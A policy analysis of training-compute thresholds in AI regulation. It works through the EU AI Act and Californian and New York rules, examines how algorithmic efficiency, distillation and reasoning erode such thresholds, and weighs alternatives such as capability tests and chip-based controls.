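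### More models pass the threshold every year

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler found that Inflection-2 was the only model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported using more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Outside estimates added a few more, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. By April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

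Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above the higher American threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, would also grow, from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. That is roughly a doubling each year. The Stack reported that Epoch AI had already identified at least 201 models above the lowest European threshold, 10²³ FLOP, and another 126 that might exceed it.

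Cheaper chips explain only a small part of this growth. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million in 2024. They cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the price would take seven years to fall to $7 million. The number of models grows much faster than computing power gets cheaper, because developers keep spending more.

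A threshold that covers many models takes more staff to enforce. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That may be enough to examine a handful of models closely, but not hundreds.

The EU's threshold has also become more cautious, although no one has amended it. In 2024, Heim and Koessler described 10²⁵ FLOP as a threshold for models at the frontier, and thought that including models below the frontier would be very cautious. Epoch AI has since estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the EU's threshold. So the threshold now covers models well below the frontier.

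### When does a capability slip below?

The same number can also become too high. If the required compute falls g-fold a year, a capability that first took C FLOP slips below a threshold T after t years, where

C / gᵗ = T

Solving for t gives

t = ln(C / T) / ln g

For C = 5 × 10²⁶ and T = 10²⁶, C / T is 5, so t is ln 5 / ln 3 ≈ 1.5 years if g is 3, and ln 5 / ln 10 ≈ 0.7 years if g is 10.

| Compute of the first model | Threshold | Time if g = 3 | Time if g = 10 |
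|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.5 years | 0.7 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.7 years | 2.7 years |

How long a threshold stays useful depends on its logarithm, so even setting it ten times lower adds only one year if g is 10 and about two years if g is 3.

A fixed threshold lasts somewhat longer for newer capabilities. The largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, so a capability that first appears a year from now might take 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁶. At the tenfold rate, the compute needed for it would fall below 10²⁶ FLOP after 1.3 years instead of 0.7. This extra time applies only to dangers that have not yet appeared.

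The formula gives the date when a good developer could reach the capability while staying under the threshold. Other developers will still exceed the threshold because they use older methods or want a more capable model. A regulator that looks only at models above the threshold may therefore not notice that the capability has become available below it.

### Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4

Two models in Epoch AI's data show how fast this can happen. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026.

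| | Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score | 147.4 | 148.2 |
| Uncertainty range | 144.4 to 154.3 | 145.1 to 154.6 |
| Training compute | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (speculative) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (likely) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP? | Yes | No |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP? | Yes | No |

Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4's general ability after 202 days with about 1/86 of the compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, the formula predicts that a model below the EU's threshold would match Grok 4 after 1.7 years, but Kimi K2.5 did so in less than seven months. At that pace, the compute needed would fall more than 3,000-fold a year, far above any credible estimate of g.

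Grok 4 probably used much more compute than its performance required. Sixteen days after its release, Alibaba released an open-weight Qwen3 model that used an estimated 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored only 1.6 points lower. That difference is well within the margin of error, so it may have been possible to match Grok 4 with less than 10²⁵ FLOP from the start. C in the formula should therefore be the least compute that would have been enough at the time. Nobody knows that number when a new capability appears, and using the first model's actual compute instead makes the threshold seem to stay useful for longer than it does.

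GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, may have used less training compute than the higher threshold, the 10²⁶ FLOP that California and New York use to define a frontier model. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, also marked speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The strongest open-weight models of that period were also below the EU's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that eight prominent ones, released between May 2025 and January 2026 by DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot, each took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Kimi K2.5 scored 6 points higher than the earliest of the eight, an updated DeepSeek-R1, and used less than 50% more compute. If these estimates are correct, the Act did not presume that any of the eight posed a systemic risk, even though their developers cannot withdraw them.

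Two models with similar ECI scores may not be equally dangerous. Kimi K2.5 could match Grok 4 overall and still be worse at hacking or biology, but a legal compute threshold doesn't measure those abilities either.

### When nobody knows the compute

The comparison stops in January because Epoch AI's table gives compute figures for almost no other models from 2026. Outsiders can calculate a model's training compute if they know how many parameters it uses for each token and how many tokens it trained on. For example, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens passes 10²⁵ FLOP if it uses more than about 56 billion parameters per token. When a developer keeps either number secret, as most closed developers do, outsiders have to guess the compute.

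Epoch AI looked for models that might have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by finding those that scored at least as well on benchmarks as the weakest models known to have passed it, such as the original GPT-4. It then tried to estimate their training compute. This made sense when only large models scored that well. It has become less useful since DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 with a third of the compute needed to reach the threshold, because a high score can now also come from a smaller, more efficient training run.

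The AI Office has an advantage over outsiders because it can ask the developer how much compute it used. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that laws with compute thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check these figures or find undisclosed training runs. A company just above the threshold could report a number just below it, or divide the training between data centres that report separately.

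Heim and Koessler point out that cloud companies could confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. This check would work well for a start-up that rents chips from an American cloud company, but much less well for a developer that owns its chips or rents them in a country that doesn't cooperate.

Keeping compute figures secret is most harmful for open-weight models, because the AI Office can't recall the weights if it learns only after their release that a model passed the threshold.

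### Is training compute a good proxy for danger?

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. Training compute is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before they start, and it rises with the cost of training, so small companies are mostly exempt. The threshold is hard to evade because using less compute with the same methods makes a model worse. They recommend using the threshold to decide which models a regulator should examine, then test results to decide which safeguards the developer needs.

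They also accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to make a model better at predicting text, which tends to make it more capable, which in turn tends to make it more dangerous. Each link is imperfect, and the errors add up. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be only about 0.5.

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker goes further and argues that compute thresholds are shortsighted. According to the summary in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk isn't stable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore how people use a model after training. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises real problems but misrepresents what existing laws use thresholds for. They think a crude number is acceptable if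 it only triggers a closer look.

That reply works well for models above the threshold that turn out to be harmless. Their developers have to write some reports and run some tests, and in the EU they can ask for an exemption. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because a model that the first filter misses usually doesn't get a closer look. Hooker's criticism has become stronger since 2024, as the eight open-weight models below 10²⁵ FLOP illustrate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a middle position, describing useful thresholds as practical compromises between what lawmakers care about and what they can measure.

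### Inference compute and distillation

Ansari compares three regimes, from the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, and none of them counts inference compute. A developer can train a smaller model and let it reason for longer or try each problem many times. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ FLOP in a model that uses more inference compute.

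That hundredfold saving is an illustration, and the evidence supports a smaller one. Early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from about ten times the training compute. But even a tenfold saving would use up a lot of a threshold's useful life. If longer reasoning divides the required training compute by r, the time becomes

t = ln(C / (r × T)) / ln g

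With C = 5 × 10²⁶, T = 10²⁶ and r = 10, the result is negative, so the capability is below the threshold from the first day. Some estimates of g already include the gains from reasoning models, so combining them with r would count those gains twice.

Heim and Koessler anticipated part of this problem. They suggested setting thresholds at about a tenth of the level otherwise necessary, to leave room for better ways of improving a model after its main training run. They didn't expect such improvements to let a model skip several generations. Reasoning alone may have used up all of that tenfold margin on some tests.

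They also recommended counting only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute. Developers have since begun training models at length on reasoning and agent tasks, so counting only the main run could now miss a large part of the total. The EU counts all the stages that improve a model before release, including generating synthetic data.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data does little to capture distillation, however. The exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax contained at most about 400 billion tokens. If Claude used 100 billion parameters per token, generating them took at most about 8 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the EU's threshold. Training Claude took far more compute, but the AI Act's list of what to count doesn't mention compute used to train a teacher model. The version of the RAISE Act that New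 York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

A company can also avoid the rules by modifying someone else's model. The Commission treats a company that fine-tunes a model as a new provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2.5, the cut-off is about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly $1.4 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. A company could therefore spend a million dollars making the model better at hacking without becoming a provider under the guidelines. The rule spares thousands of harmless projects from paperwork, but its cut-off doesn't depend on how dangerous a modification is.

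### Moving the threshold

The AI Act already allows the Commission to change the compute threshold without a new law. *Article 51* requires it to do so when necessary for the thresholds "to reflect the state of the art", citing algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) praises this arrangement because algorithmic progress would soon make any fixed threshold outdated.

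The Commission has been slow to use the power. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) says that in July 2025 the Commission planned to brief EU governments that September on updating the threshold. By April 2026 it still hadn't committed to an update, and Ansari's paper from September lists the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP.

Adjusting the threshold is difficult partly because there are good reasons both to raise it and to lower it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and a higher one would also let the AI Office concentrate on the few largest models. But the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

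Suppose the threshold follows the frontier and rises fourfold a year. A capability then slips below it faster, because the threshold rises while the compute requirement falls. With h as the threshold's annual growth, the time becomes

t = ln(C / T) / ln(g × h)

In the example with C = 5 × 10²⁶ and a threshold that starts at 10²⁶, the time falls from 8.4 months to 5.2 months if g is 10, and from 18 months to 8 months if g is 3.

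A threshold that follows a capability has to fall as fast as the compute needed to reach that capability. A threshold that started at 10²⁶ FLOP and fell tenfold a year would reach 10²³ after three years. Epoch AI has counted at least 201 models above that level, and a training run of that size costs about $70,000 at 2024 prices. The regulator would then have to supervise university groups and small start-ups, most of which pose no danger.

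Another proposal is to measure effective compute, which adjusts the raw number for improvements in training methods. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP today would count as 10²⁶ if methods had become ten times as efficient since some base year. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. Plausible rates of improvement range from twofold to fiftyfold a year, so after two years the raw number would be multiplied by anywhere from 4 to 2,500. With that much uncertainty, many developers could not tell in advance whether a model would exceed the legal threshold.

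A compute threshold that follows the frontier is still worth having for identifying the developers most likely to discover new dangers. It can't also be used to track dangers already discovered, which need a rule based on something other than compute.

### Capability tests

The most direct alternative to a compute threshold is to test whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as hacking. A hacking test would measure what Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 can do, regardless of how they were trained. It would also capture gains from distillation and longer reasoning, as long as the testers allow the model enough tokens.

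Tests have weaknesses that FLOP counts don't. A developer can't run them before training, so the results come too late to be used to require better security during the training run. Heim and Koessler note that a developer could also lower a model's score on a benchmark without making the model much less capable. Testers can also make honest mistakes, as when Japan's first test of GLM-5.3 used the wrong settings.

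Someone also has to decide what counts as passing. Martino Lena argues that developers now make many of these choices themselves, including what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and that the law doesn't require them to disclose them as choices. Lena proposes a public list of such choices so that the AI Office could compare developers without making them all choose the same way.

EU law may also miss models that trail the frontier. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler interpret "most advanced" as a moving standard. If they are right, an open-weight model eight months behind the frontier might not qualify, even if it has an ability that was alarming when a closed model first showed it. The existence of better models wouldn't make that ability less dangerous to a hospital.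 To cover such models, a designation rule would have to name fixed abilities, such as completing a realistic network attack.

Testing every model this way would be wasteful, so a regulator could start with a cheap screen that uses several signals, such as compute, public benchmark scores and whether the developer plans to publish the weights. Developers could game any one signal, but they would struggle to build a popular model that looks weak on all of them. Heim and Koessler similarly suggest combining compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, and with user numbers to catch the most widely used ones.

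### Rules for companies

Laws can also attach duties to a company instead of a model. California partly does this with its revenue threshold, although a company must first train a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A law could drop the FLOP threshold and cover any AI developer that spends more than a set amount on research and computing.

This would avoid arguments about which FLOP to count. It would have covered OpenAI in August 2025 whether or not GPT-5 passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Leading developers have used new models internally for weeks or months before release, and the duties could also extend to that use.

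But spending rules work best for the leading developers, and a capability is usually spread by companies that catch up with them later. A limit that covered only the biggest spenders would exempt companies such as MiniMax and Z.ai, and one low enough to include them would also cover many ordinary companies. Most of the leading open-weight developers are also in China, and those with few assets in Europe or America may have little to fear from a fine there.

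Company rules and thresholds that follow the frontier therefore have much the same effect. Under either, a government learns early what the leading developers have built, which gives defenders time to prepare, but neither limits what a follower can publish later.

### What control over chips still limits

Even when training a dangerous model becomes cheap, the number of chips someone has still limits how many copies they can run. Suppose a criminal group rents 24 data-centre chips and gets 10,000 tokens a second from a large open-weight model. That is about 860 million tokens a day, enough for eight or nine attempts at AISI's simulated network attack if each uses the full 100 million tokens allowed. With 100,000 of the same chips, a company or government could make about 36,000 such attempts a day.

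The difference matters most for harms that grow with the number of attempts, such as fraud or attacks on thousands of companies at once. It matters much less for someone who needs one working exploit or one good plan for producing a pathogen. Defenders with more chips can also use the same model to check far more code than attackers can.

Governments can supervise some of this computing through the companies that provide it. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor or restrict the running of models, including identity checks on cloud customers. The commercial technology needed for fifteen of them already exists. But Ansari rates none of them adequate against a state that runs its own models, and fine-tuning a model removes any that are built into it. Supervision through providers also doesn't reach people who run a small model on their own computer.

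Access to chips also still determines who can train the next frontier model. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will take 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2025 and require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. A project of that size is hard to hide, so a government that can count large data centres will know roughly who could reach a new capability first, even if it can no longer control older ones.

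This kind of control could support an international agreement to pause frontier development, but it also weakens over time. Gan models a pause during which inspectors count chips and audit data centres while total compute keeps doubling every six months. A country that breaks the agreement after two years has far more computing power than it had at the start. In Gan's example, the follower's time to catch up with the frozen frontier falls from 12 months to 5.7 months.

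The other side then has less time to notice and respond, so inspectors have to watch more closely. After about 19 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months. These figures depend on assumed values for what each country gains from a pause, so they are not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. But they suggest that a treaty would last longer if it limited the growth in chips as well as the size of training runs.
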